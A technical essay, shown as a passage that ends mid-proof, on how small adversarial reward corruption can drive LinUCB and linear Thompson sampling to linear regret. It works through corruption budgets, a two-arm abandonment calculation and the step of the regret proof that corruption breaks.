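# Why small reward corruption makes LinUCB and Thompson sampling incur linear regret

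## Linear bandits, the two algorithms, and what counts as corruption

A multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty in which a learner picks one of several options, or arms, each round and sees a noisy reward for that arm only. The learner therefore has to divide its rounds between arms that already look good and arms it knows too little about. In a linear bandit, each arm has a feature vector, a short list of numbers, and its average reward is a linear function of those numbers. Two standard algorithms are LinUCB, which picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, and linear Thompson sampling (LinTS), which draws a plausible reward function at random and picks the best arm under it. With uncorrupted rewards, both lose less and less per round as they learn. Since 2018 researchers have argued that an adversary can undo this by altering the rewards by a total that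 grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

### Choosing articles and measuring the loss

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) introduced LinUCB in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* to choose which article from a changing pool to show each visitor to a news site. The articles are the arms, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so an article's mean reward is its click-through rate. Features of the visitor and the article let the algorithm use what it learns from one visitor when choosing for the next. On a log of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the features.

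Suppose that the best article has a click-through rate of 5% and the next best 4%. The difference between them, 0.01, is the gap, written Δ. Every time the site shows the second article it gives up a hundredth of a click on average, and regret is the sum of these losses over the horizon $T$, the total number of rounds:

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^{*}-\mu_{a_t}\right).$$

$\mu^{*}$ is the mean reward of the best arm, and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the mean reward of the arm chosen in round $t$. If visitors differ, the best arm and $\mu^{*}$ can change from round to round. A site that showed the second article to all of a million visitors would have a regret of 10,000 clicks, and twice that after two million. This regret is linear in $T$ because the average loss per visitor stays the same. Sub-linear regret grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

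### One parameter or many

Papers on linear bandits use two reward models under nearly the same name. In the shared-parameter model, each arm $a$ has its own $d$-dimensional feature vector $x_a$, and all arms share one unknown vector $\theta$, so the mean reward is $x_a^\top\theta$. In the separate-parameter model, all arms face the same vector $x_t$ in round $t$, such as a description of the visitor, and each arm has its own unknown vector $\theta_a$, so the mean reward is $x_t^\top\theta_a$. Li and colleagues first presented LinUCB with separate parameters. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020), which proves some of the best-known attack results, also uses separate parameters.

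The choice of model matters a good deal to an attacker. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) points out that when each arm has its own parameter, an altered reward shifts only the estimate for the arm that produced it. When the arms share a parameter, the same alteration shifts the common estimate and therefore the predicted reward of every arm with overlapping features. This can help or hurt the attacker.

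The separate model is a special case of the shared one. We can stack the $K$ vectors $\theta_a$ into one vector with $Kd$ entries and give arm $a$ a feature vector that holds $x_t$ in its own block and zeros elsewhere. The feature vectors of different arms are then perpendicular, and the regression splits into $K$ separate ones. A theorem about the separate model therefore covers only shared-parameter problems whose arms have nothing in common, and it may not hold when arms resemble each other.

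### The estimate and the two rules

Both algorithms estimate $\theta$ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda>0$ on large parameters. Write $x_s$ for the features of the arm chosen in round $s$ and $y_s$ for the reward the learner saw. At the start of round $t$,

$$V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}x_s x_s^\top,\qquad \hat\theta_t=V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}x_s y_s .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $V_t$ records how much the learner has sampled in each direction. The predicted reward of an arm with features $x$ is $x^\top\hat\theta_t$. The uncertainty of that prediction is proportional to the width $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}$, which is large when few past choices resembled $x$. If the arms' feature vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, an arm chosen $n$ times has width $1/\sqrt{\lambda+n}$, which is about 0.1 after a hundred choices.

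LinUCB gives every arm the index

$$x^\top\hat\theta_t+\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$$

and picks the highest. The multiplier $\beta_t$ is the confidence radius. Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, set it to

$$\beta_t=\sigma\sqrt{d\log\frac{1+t/\lambda}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\lambda},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the size of the noise and $\delta$ is the probability with which the learner accepts that its bounds may fail. (The formula assumes that $\theta$ and all feature vectors have length at most 1.) With this radius, and with honest rewards, the true mean of every arm lies within $\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ of its estimate in all rounds at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

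That result comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*. Their own algorithm, now usually called OFUL, searches over all arms and all parameters in an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta_t$ for the pair with the highest predicted reward. For a given arm, the highest prediction within the ellipsoid is exactly the index above, so the two rules agree. The original LinUCB differs only in its multiplier. Li and colleagues used a constant, $1+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$, whereas the later analysis uses a multiplier that grows like $\sqrt{\log t}$. Only a growing radius can slowly widen the margin around an arm that the algorithm has stopped choosing.

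LinTS replaces the fixed margin with a random one. The idea of choosing an arm with the probability that it is the best goes back to a 1933 paper by Thompson, and Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, gave the first substantial regret bounds for the linear case. In each round their algorithm draws

$$\tilde\theta_t\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\hat\theta_t,\;v^2V_t^{-1}\right),\qquad v=R\sqrt{9d\ln(T/\delta)},$$

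and picks the arm with the largest $x^\top\tilde\theta_t$. They take $\lambda=1$, and $R$ is the noise scale, in the role of $\sigma$ above. The Gaussian serves only to generate the draws: their analysis does not need the rewards themselves to be Gaussian.

An arm's sampled value then has mean $x^\top\hat\theta_t$ and standard deviation $v\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, so LinTS uses the same two quantities as LinUCB. However, an outsider who knows the whole history can compute which arm LinUCB will pick next, but only the probability that LinTS will pick each arm.

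### What honest rewards guarantee

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that when every observed reward is the true mean plus zero-mean noise, their algorithm's regret is of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This worst-case bound covers infinite arm sets and problems whose gaps are so small, relative to $T$, that the learner can barely tell the arms apart.

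With a fixed gap the picture is much better. In any round the loss $r_t$ is either zero or at least Δ, and so $r_t\le r_t^2/\Delta$. The sum of the squared losses grows only polylogarithmically, that is, like a power of $\log T$, and dividing it by Δ gives a regret of order

$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\log^2T+d\log T+d^2\log\log T\right).$$

The older UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm, from which LinUCB takes its name, has expected regret of order $K\log T/\Delta$ on the ordinary bandit with $K$ unrelated arms.

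The same proof shows that the algorithm chooses inferior arms at most on the order of $d^2\log^2T/\Delta^2$ times, a share of the rounds that approaches zero as $T$ grows. The guarantee is good because the algorithm so rarely chooses arms that look worse.

The proved bounds for LinTS are somewhat weaker. Agrawal and Goyal's theorem gives the smaller of $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ and $d\sqrt{T\log N}$, where $N$ is the number of arms and other logarithmic factors are again omitted. The best possible guarantee over infinite arm sets is of order $d\sqrt T$. Ding and colleagues attribute a $d\sqrt T$ bound to both algorithms, which overstates Agrawal and Goyal's result by a factor of $\sqrt d$ or $\sqrt{\log N}$. This error does not affect the growth in $T$, which is what matters under corruption. Agrawal and Goyal's theorem also does not give a better bound when the gap is fixed, so the polylogarithmic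 rate above should be attributed only to OFUL.

### What the adversary may change and how to count it

Online advertising supplies the usual example of dishonest rewards. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe bots that keep making searches which trigger a certain ad and then never click on it. The ad's click-through rate appears to be very low, and a competitor's ad takes its place. In the notation of linear bandits, the learner now sees

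$$y_t=x_t^\top\theta+\eta_t+c_t,$$

with $\eta_t$ the honest noise and $c_t$ the adversary's change. The corruption budget $C$ limits the total, $\sum_t|c_t|\le C$.

Some authors count corrupted rounds instead. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) introduces $C$ as the number of corrupted rounds but uses total magnitude in its formal results. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no single change can exceed 1, so the total magnitude is never larger than the number of corrupted rounds. It can be far smaller. For example, a thousand changes of 0.01 have a total magnitude of only 10. For clicks the two measures are equal, because faking or suppressing a click changes the reward by exactly 1.

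Regret can be measured with the true rewards or the altered ones. Gupta and colleagues use the true means, as the definition above does, while Lykouris and colleagues use the altered rewards. Corruption can change the learner's total and the best arm's total by at most $C$ each, so the two versions of expected regret differ by at most $2C$. When $C$ is logarithmic in $T$, regret that is linear under one definition is also linear under the other.

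More hangs on what the adversary knows when it acts. A strong adversary sees which arm the learner has chosen and then alters the reward. A weak adversary has to fix its changes for all arms before the learner draws one. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, showed that this difference in timing amounts to a difference in accounting. A strong adversary loses nothing by writing its plan down in advance, as a list with an entry $\epsilon_t(a)$ for the change it will make if arm $a$ comes up. What matters is which entries it has to pay for. The strong budget charges only the entry that the adversary carries out, and the weak budget charges the largest entry on the list, whether or not that arm comes up:

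$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\epsilon_t(a_t)|,\qquad C_\infty=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a|\epsilon_t(a)| .$$

The two budgets are equal against LinUCB. The adversary can compute which arm LinUCB will choose next, so it can make that arm's entry the only non-zero one in its list, and the largest entry is then the corruption it carries out. Lykouris and colleagues had already noted that an adversary can interfere with the best arm exactly when a deterministic learner is about to select it. Liu and colleagues proved that every deterministic algorithm must suffer regret of order $d\sqrt T+dC_\infty$ on some problem. A suitable randomised algorithm can reduce the second term to $\sqrt d\,C_\infty$.

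LinTS draws its arm at random, so strong and weak adversaries need different budgets. Suppose that it picks the best arm with probability 1 in 100 in each round, and that the adversary wants to lower the reward by 0.5 every time this happens. A strong adversary uses 0.5 of its budget only when the arm is drawn. A weak one has to include the corruption in its list every round, so it uses about 50 for each altered observation. A strong adversary gains even more against some other randomised algorithms. Many algorithms for adversarial bandits divide each observed reward by the probability of the arm that produced it, and Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain that a unit of corruption on a rarely drawn arm then shifts the estimate by the inverse of that probability. Ridge regression involves no such division, so against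 LinTS the strong adversary needs a smaller budget than the weak one but does not get this amplification.

Both budgets remain in use. Di and Gu count the change to the chosen arm, whereas a corollary on corruption in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) counts changes made to all arms before the choice. A bound in terms of "$C$" therefore means little until one knows which budget it refers to.

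| Work | Reward model | When the adversary commits | What it pays for in a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | unrelated arms, no features | before the draw | largest change to any arm |
| Gupta and colleagues | unrelated arms, no features | before the draw | largest change to any arm |
| Garcelon and colleagues | separate parameter for each arm | after the choice | change to the chosen arm |
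| Wang and colleagues | shared parameter, fixed arms | after the choice | change to the chosen arm |
| Ding and colleagues | shared parameter, changing features | after the choice | change to the chosen arm |

### The claim that a little corruption is enough

Ding and colleagues argue that LinUCB and LinTS are vulnerable because they are close to optimal, and so "will stop pulling the sub-optimal arms eventually". Under attack, the best arm looks sub-optimal, so the algorithms stop choosing it too and fail completely. For LinUCB, Ding and colleagues state that regret becomes linear once the attack budget reaches the order of $\log T$.

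Ding and colleagues rely on Garcelon and colleagues for that figure, but the earlier paper uses separate parameters instead of a shared one. It also measures how much corruption is needed to make an algorithm choose a target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, rather than regret. Linear regret follows if the target is worse than the best arm by a fixed gap, but extending the result to a shared parameter needs a further argument.

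The idea is older than either paper and does not depend on linear rewards. In 2018 Lykouris and colleagues observed that classic bandit algorithms base most of their decisions on a few observations from an initial phase. Their clearest case is active arm elimination, a relative of UCB that tries all arms in turn and permanently discards an arm once its confidence interval lies wholly below another's. An inferior arm survives for only about $\log T/\Delta^2$ tries, so the algorithm chooses the arm for all remaining rounds based on a logarithmic amount of data. An adversary who corrupts the first $O(\log T)$ steps can therefore get the best arm discarded, and the algorithm cannot recover because it never tries that arm again. A year later, Gupta and colleagues made the same point about both UCB and elimination.

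This argument is nearly complete for an algorithm that eliminates arms, but LinUCB and LinTS never discard an arm. An arm that LinUCB has neglected keeps a wide margin, which can grow with the confidence radius, and LinTS has some chance of selecting a neglected arm in every round. A corrupted start can make these two algorithms choose worse arms for a few rounds or for nearly all of them, depending on how long they take to select the best arm again.

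## A calculation of how the best arm is abandoned

An example with two arms that share no features is enough to show how long corruption keeps LinUCB and LinTS from playing the best arm. The calculations below are original except where a paper is named. They replace each average of noisy rewards with its expected value, so they describe typical outcomes and are not theorems.

### The condition for abandonment

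Suppose the two arms' feature vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. If we ignore the small penalty $\lambda$, the index of an arm pulled $N$ times is its average reward plus a margin of $\beta/\sqrt N$, so LinUCB reduces to ordinary UCB.

Let the best arm have mean $\mu_1$ and its rival $\mu_1-\Delta$. The rival has had many tries, so its margin is close to zero and its index is close to its true mean. The adversary has lowered the best arm's rewards by a total of $C$ over $N$ tries, which brings its average down to $\mu_1-C/N$. LinUCB passes over the best arm when

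$$\mu_1-\frac{C}{N}+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt N}<\mu_1-\Delta,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad C>N\Delta+\beta\sqrt N .$$

The first term, $N\Delta$, is the corruption needed to make the two arms look equally good. The second, $\beta\sqrt N$, is the extra corruption needed to cancel the exploration bonus LinUCB adds to an arm it has seldom tried.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) proves a lower bound with the same two terms for UCB with $\beta=3\sigma\sqrt{\log t}$. In the last round in which UCB chooses the inferior arm, the best arm must have the lower index. If the best arm has been chosen in only a small share of the rounds by then, the adversary must already have changed rewards by a total of at least $N\Delta+0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{N\log t}$. The constant falls from 3 to 0.22 because the proof allows for noise that favours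 the adversary and for the inferior arm's own confidence margin. Noise shifts an average of $N$ rewards by about $\sigma/\sqrt N$. The confidence margin is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log t}$, which grows so slowly that noise still matters at any practical horizon.

### Why the budget is logarithmic

The right-hand side of the condition increases with $N$, so an adversary would like to do all its damage in the first few tries. What stops it is usually a limit on each change. A click, for instance, can only fall from 1 to 0. If the adversary can lower a reward by at most $c$ on average, then $C$ is at most $cN$, and the condition requires

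$$N>\frac{\beta^2}{(c-\Delta)^2},\qquad C\approx\frac{c\,\beta^2}{(c-\Delta)^2}.$$

If $c$ is no larger than Δ, the best arm still appears at least as good as its rival, and LinUCB never abandons it, however many rewards are lowered. If $c$ is larger than Δ, the required budget is proportional to $\beta^2$, the squared radius of LinUCB. This grows like $d\log T$, so the budget is proportional to the dimension $d$ and logarithmic in the horizon $T$. Larger changes require a smaller total budget: $2\beta^2/\Delta$ for changes of $2\Delta$, and about $\beta^2/c$ for changes much larger than Δ.

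*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound of the same form. If the adversary keeps the best arm's average a fixed distance $\Delta_0$ below the target arm's average, UCB with radius $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t}$ tries the best arm at most $2+9\sigma^2\log T/\Delta_0^2$ times. The numerator is $\beta^2$, and $\Delta_0$ corresponds to $c-\Delta$.

An adversary that can change a single reward by any amount needs to corrupt only one reward from the best arm. Setting $N=1$ in the condition gives $C>\Delta+\beta$, which is of order $\sqrt{\log T}$. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) describes this attack for a known horizon. UCB begins by trying each arm once, and the adversary lowers the first reward of every arm except the target by slightly more than the margin's largest value. Jun and colleagues had earlier obtained the same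 order by letting $\Delta_0$ grow like $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$.

An adversary who does not know the horizon cannot tell how large the margin will become, so Zuo's attack pushes the arm's average down by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of times the arm has been tried. Since the margin grows only like $\sqrt{\log t}$, UCB returns to the arm about $\tfrac12\log\log T$ times, and the total corruption stays near $\sqrt{\log T}$. This smaller total requires rewards with no lower limit. Clicks and ratings have one, so the logarithmic figure applies to them.

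### Seventeen zeros in 50,000 rounds

Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, ran simulations with two arms whose means are 0.9 and 0.8, a horizon of 50,000 rounds, and the index

$$\text{average reward}+\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{N}} .$$

Here $\log T$ is 10.82, so $\beta$ is 3.29. Suppose the adversary replaces every reward from the better arm with zero. The arm's average is then exactly zero, so its index equals the margin. After sixteen zeros the index is $3.29/4=0.822$, still above the rival's mean of 0.8. After seventeen it is 0.798. The rival's index never falls below about 0.8, so UCB should not choose the better arm again. The adversary has lowered seventeen rewards by an average of 0.9 each, or 15.3 in total, and the formula above gives 15.2.

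UCB now loses 0.1 in every round except the seventeen in which it tried the better arm, for a total regret of just under 5,000. With uncorrupted rewards, it would stop trying the worse arm once that arm's margin had shrunk to about the gap, after $\log T/\Delta^2\approx1{,}080$ tries, for a regret of 108. Including the better arm's own small margin lowers these figures to 820 tries and a regret of 82. Corruption of about 15 has therefore raised the regret about fiftyfold.

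The number seventeen depends on the radius $\beta$. The LinUCB radius that Ding and colleagues use, with $d=2$, $\sigma=\tfrac12$, $\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, is 3.78 at round 50,000, and abandonment then takes 22 zeros. A common textbook version of UCB has the much larger radius $\sqrt{8\log t}$ and needs 136. However, the corruption needed for abandonment and the regret with honest rewards are both proportional to $\beta^2$, so the textbook version would also have about eight times as much regret with honest rewards as UCB with the radius that gives seventeen.

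If an adversary attacks only the better arm, UCB chooses the target arm for longer and longer stretches as the zeros accumulate, and it does not try the better arm for the seventeenth time until about round 21,700. Xu and colleagues' attack avoids this delay, and the adversary does not need to see which arm the learner has chosen. For the first 34 rounds, the adversary sets both arms' rewards to 0, so the arms look equally bad and UCB tries each about seventeen times. For the next 66 rounds, it sets the target arm's reward to 1 and the better arm's to 0. If UCB chooses the target throughout those 66 rounds, the target's average rises to $66/83\approx0.80$, which is its true mean. The adversary can then stop after 100 rounds, because the target's uncorrupted rewards will keep its average there.

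### What a smaller budget does

The effect of a smaller budget depends on whether the radius grows during the run. Suppose that $\beta_t^2=b^2\log t$ for some constant $b$, and that the adversary lowers every reward from the best arm by $c$ until its budget is gone. Whenever the growing margin lifts the arm's index back to the rival's level, LinUCB tries the arm, and another corrupted reward brings the index down again. By round $t$ this has happened about $b^2\log t/(c-\Delta)^2$ times, and the adversary has spent

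$$C(t)\approx\kappa_0\log t,\qquad \kappa_0=\frac{c\,b^2}{(c-\Delta)^2}.$$

A corruption budget of $\kappa\log T$ therefore runs out at about round $T^{\kappa/\kappa_0}$. Until then LinUCB chooses the worse arm in almost every round, so the regret is about $\Delta\,T^{\kappa/\kappa_0}$. The regret is of order $\sqrt T$ when $\kappa=\kappa_0/2$ and $T^{0.9}$ when $\kappa=0.9\,\kappa_0$, both of which are sub-linear but far larger than $\log T$. It becomes linear at $\kappa=\kappa_0$.

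A constant budget $C$ runs out at about round $e^{C/\kappa_0}$, regardless of the horizon $T$. This delay is exponential in the budget, but the average loss per round still goes to zero as $T$ grows. Linear regret therefore requires a budget that grows with $\log T$, at least when the radius grows and the size of each reward change is bounded.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* that UCB with radius $\sqrt{8\log t}$ and rewards between 0 and 1 has sub-linear regret whatever the adversary does, provided the total corruption is at most $(\log T)^{1-\epsilon}$ for some $\epsilon>0$. The proof uses the fact that, for any sequence of rewards, after an initial period UCB has tried every arm at least $\log(t/2)$ times by round $t$. Corruption of a smaller order than $\log T$, spread over at least that many tries,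 shifts an arm's average reward by an amount that goes to zero. Their regret bound contains a power of $T$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1. The calculation above suggests that the true regret is smaller, since $e^{(\log T)^{1-\epsilon}/\kappa_0}$ grows more slowly than any power of $T$.

A radius that uses $\log T$ from the first round gives a sharper threshold. It makes the best arm's margin large from the start, so if too few rewards are corrupted, the arm's index stays above the rival's mean by a fixed amount. LinUCB returns to the best arm once the rival's margin shrinks below that amount, which takes on the order of $\log T$ rounds. Regret therefore stays logarithmic until the corruption budget reaches the critical value, where it becomes linear. The table shows both kinds of radius for the example with means 0.9 and 0.8.

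| Zeros given to the better arm | Total corruption | Round of its next try, margin $\sqrt{\log T/N}$ | Round of its next try, margin $\sqrt{\log t/N}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 30 | 140 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 200 | 1,800 |
| 15 | 13.5 | 4,500 | 24,000 |
| 16 | 14.4 | 21,700 | 42,000 |
| 17 | 15.3 | after the end of the run | after the end of the run |

The regret that the attack causes is about a tenth of the round number in each case. Under the growing margin, ten zeros cost the learner about 180, and the next five cost it more than 2,000. (The last column includes the rival's own margin. The simpler formula $T^{\kappa/\kappa_0}$ leaves it out and gives somewhat shorter delays, 600 rounds for ten zeros and 15,000 for fifteen.)

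LinUCB's theoretical radius contains $\log(t/\delta)$, so it behaves like the growing version if $\delta$ is a constant and partly like the $\log T$ version if $\delta=1/T$. The original LinUCB uses a constant multiplier, which makes it more fragile than either. For $\delta=0.05$ the multiplier is 2.36, and in the same example nine zero rewards are enough at any horizon, so a constant budget of about 8 produces linear regret. With a constant radius, an unlucky run of uncorrupted rewards can also make the algorithm abandon the best arm permanently.

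### Why the loss comes from waiting

LinUCB recovers quickly once it tries the best arm again and receives an uncorrupted reward. In the abandonment condition, each uncorrupted try adds 1 to $N$ and nothing to $C$, so the right-hand side, $N\Delta+\beta\sqrt N$, rises while the left-hand side stays the same. If the arm's index had just reached the rival's level, one more uncorrupted try raises it above that level on average, and each later one increases the lead.

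An uncorrupted reward raises the index in expectation, even though another try shrinks the arm's margin, because the average gains more than the margin loses. At the moment of the retry, the arm's average is below its true mean by about $\Delta+\beta/\sqrt N$, and one uncorrupted reward raises the average by $1/(N+1)$ of that distance in expectation. The margin shrinks by only about $\beta/(2N^{3/2})$, roughly half of what the $\beta/\sqrt N$ term adds to the average. In the example, the index is 0.798 after seventeen zeros, and an eighteenth, uncorrupted reward with mean 0.9 raises it to 0.825 in expectation.

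The better arm's estimate may stay far too low for a long time. After that eighteenth try, its average is about 0.05, while its true mean is 0.9. LinUCB incurs no regret while it corrects the estimate, because it is now choosing the best arm. Nearly all the regret comes from the period in which LinUCB does not try the arm at all.

An uncorrupted reward can also be zero. With probability 0.1, the visitor on the eighteenth try does not click, the index falls to 0.775, and the wait begins again. Under the growing margin, each additional zero multiplies the waiting time by $e^{0.64}\approx1.9$, whether it comes from the adversary or from chance.

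### Thompson sampling

With the same two arms, Thompson sampling draws the best arm's value from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_1-C/N$ and standard deviation $v/\sqrt N$, while the rival's value is nearly fixed at $\mu_1-\Delta$. If every change has size $c$, the best arm's draw has to exceed its own mean by $c-\Delta$ to win, which is

$$z=\frac{(c-\Delta)\sqrt N}{v}$$

standard deviations. The probability of such a draw is $e^{-z^2/2}/z$ up to a constant factor, a form of tail bound that Agrawal and Goyal also use in their analysis. The chance of a retry in any one round is therefore roughly

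$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{N(c-\Delta)^2}{2v^2}\right),$$

which falls exponentially in the number of corrupted tries.

The adversary succeeds once this chance is below about $1/T$, since the algorithm will then probably not try the arm again before the end of the run. This requires

$$N\approx\frac{2v^2\log T}{(c-\Delta)^2}.$$

If $v$ is a constant, as in the usual Thompson sampling for unrelated arms, the budget is again of order $\log T$. As before, the expected wait for a retry is the inverse of its probability, so the wait is a power of $T$ for a smaller budget of $\kappa\log T$ and constant for a constant budget. An uncorrupted retry again helps, because it increases $N$ while $C$ stays fixed, which lowers $z$, a quantity proportional to $(C-N\Delta)/\sqrt N$.

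In the example, with $v=1$, Thompson sampling has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of choosing the better arm in each round after seventeen zeros. UCB would have abandoned the arm at that point, but Thompson sampling would retry it more than twenty times on average over 50,000 rounds, even if the chance never improved. About 27 zeros would reduce the chance to 1 in 60,000.

If the adversary can lower a single reward without limit, the critical budget is again of order $\sqrt{\log T}$ for constant $v$. Zuo's proof for Thompson sampling shows that with a budget just below this, at most $\Delta+0.1\sqrt{\log T}$, the algorithm still picks the best arm with probability at least $T^{-0.1}$ in each round. Between rounds $T/5$ and $T/2$ it therefore picks that arm at least $T^{0.8}$ times, enough to make the corruption negligible. In the second half of the run, it picks the best arm in a constant share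 of the rounds.

LinTS differs in one respect that changes the budget. Its regret analysis does not use a constant $v$ but $v^2=9R^2d\ln(T/\delta)$, which grows with the horizon. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) gives another version, with $v^2=(24/\epsilon)R^2d\ln(t/\delta)$ for a parameter $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, which is larger still when $t$ is close to $T$. Putting the first of these into the formula for $N$ gives

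$$N\approx\frac{18R^2d\,\ln(T/\delta)\,\log T}{(c-\Delta)^2},$$

which is of order $d\log^2T$. One logarithm comes from the need to make retries rarer than one in $T$, and the other from the inflated variance. A budget of order $\log T$ is not enough here, because it leaves the chance of a retry at a constant level however long the horizon. Even a single change of unlimited size has to be of order $\sqrt d\log T$ instead of $\sqrt{\log T}$.

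This weakens the claim that a logarithmic amount of corruption causes linear regret in both algorithms. For bounded rewards, the calculation supports the claim for LinUCB and for Thompson sampling with a fixed variance, but not for the version of LinTS with a proved regret bound. That version is still vulnerable to a small amount of corruption, because the larger budget it requires, $\log^2T$, is a vanishing fraction of $T$.

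*Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026) connects the inflated variance with tempering, a statistical technique that gives data less than their full weight. If each reward, corrupted or not, counts as $1/v^2$ of an observation, the adversary needs $v^2$ times as many corrupted rewards. In the example, $R=\tfrac12$, $d=2$ and $\delta=0.01$ give $v^2\approx69$, so the adversary needs about 1,800 zeros instead of 27, with a total corruption of more than 1,600.

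Honest rewards lose the same share of their weight. After 10,000 tries of the worse arm, its sampled value still has a standard deviation of 0.083, almost as large as the gap of 0.1. Even without an attack, LinTS would therefore keep choosing the worse arm fairly often for most of the 50,000 rounds. Practitioners who reduce $v$ to avoid this also reduce the corruption an adversary needs. Garcelon and colleagues, for example, used a much smaller multiplier in their experiments than in their theoretical description of LinTS.

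### Why lowering is cheap and raising is expensive

An adversary could also make the worse arm look better rather than making the best arm look worse. In the example, this means raising the worse arm's mean from 0.8 to slightly above 0.9. Each reward changes by only about 0.1, compared with 0.9 for each reward set to zero, but the changes total about 5,000 over 50,000 rounds, more than three hundred times the total change from seventeen zeros. Jun and colleagues explain in a footnote that if this attack works, the learner chooses the target arm in almost every round, and the adversary has to raise the reward each time. If the adversary lowers the best arm's rewards, the learner chooses that arm less often as the attack succeeds, so the adversary has fewer rewards to change.

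The two strategies also differ in their effect after the adversary stops. A low estimate is never corrected if the learner has stopped trying the arm. An inflated estimate makes the learner choose the arm, and each choice brings an uncorrupted reward that reduces the error. If the adversary adds a total of $B$ to the worse arm's rewards, the arm's average after $n$ tries is too high by $B/n$. That average exceeds the best arm's mean only while $n$ is less than $B/\Delta$. The learner loses $\Delta$ in each of those rounds, so the added regret is about $B$, or about 15 for a corruption of 15.

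Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, proved that this holds in general for unrelated arms. In their model each arm belongs to someone who wants the learner to choose it as often as possible, such as a restaurant that offers discounts to get better ratings on a recommendation site. Each owner can alter only the rewards of its own arm, within a budget. For UCB, an inferior arm $i$ with budget $B_i$ adds at most about

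$$\max\left\{3B_i,\ \frac{81\sigma^2\ln T}{\Delta_i}\right\}$$

to the regret, where $\Delta_i$ is its distance from the best arm. The bound for Thompson sampling has the same form with different constants. Regret is therefore sub-linear whenever the total budget is. Against UCB, an owner's best strategy is to spend the whole budget on the arm's first try, and Feng and colleagues show that the regret then really does grow in proportion to the budget.

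Their upper bounds hold even if the owners lower rewards as well as raise them, so the bounds also cover a single adversary who can raise or lower the rewards of every arm except the best one. For unrelated arms, an adversary with a logarithmic budget can therefore cause linear regret only if it can lower the best arm's rewards. This protection depends on each arm having its own average. If arms share a parameter, an adversary may be able to lower the best arm's estimate without changing its rewards.

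## Which step of the regret proofs corruption breaks

The two-arm calculation gives linear regret after corruption of order $\log T$, while the regret theorem for LinUCB gives an upper bound of order $d\sqrt T$. The results are consistent because the theorem assumes that every reward is the true mean plus zero-mean noise. Going through the proof shows where it uses this assumption and how much corruption is possible before it fails.

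### The proof with honest rewards

Write $w_t(x)=\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ for the width of an arm and $x_*$ for the features of the best arm. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true parameter satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta_t-\theta\|_{V_t}\le\beta_t$$

in every round. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this gives the familiar guarantee for single arms, that no predicted reward is off by more than $\beta_t w_t(x)$.

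The best arm's index is therefore at least its true mean. LinUCB picks the arm with the highest index, so the chosen arm's index is also at least the best arm's true mean:

$$x_t^\top\hat\theta_t+\beta_t w_t(x_t)\;\ge\;x_*^\top\hat\theta_t+\beta_t w_t(x_*)\;\ge\;x_*^\top\theta .$$

This property is called optimism. The chosen arm's index also cannot exceed its own true mean by more than $2\beta_t w_t(x_t)$, so the loss in the round satisfies

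$$r_t\le 2\beta_t w_t(x_t).$$

The bound no longer depends on the best arm. LinUCB can incur large regret in a round only if it is very uncertain about the arm it chooses, and choosing that arm reduces the uncertainty.

The elliptical potential lemma limits how often this can happen. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and $\lambda\ge1$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t(x_t)^2\le 2d\log\!\left(1+\frac{T}{d\lambda}\right).$$

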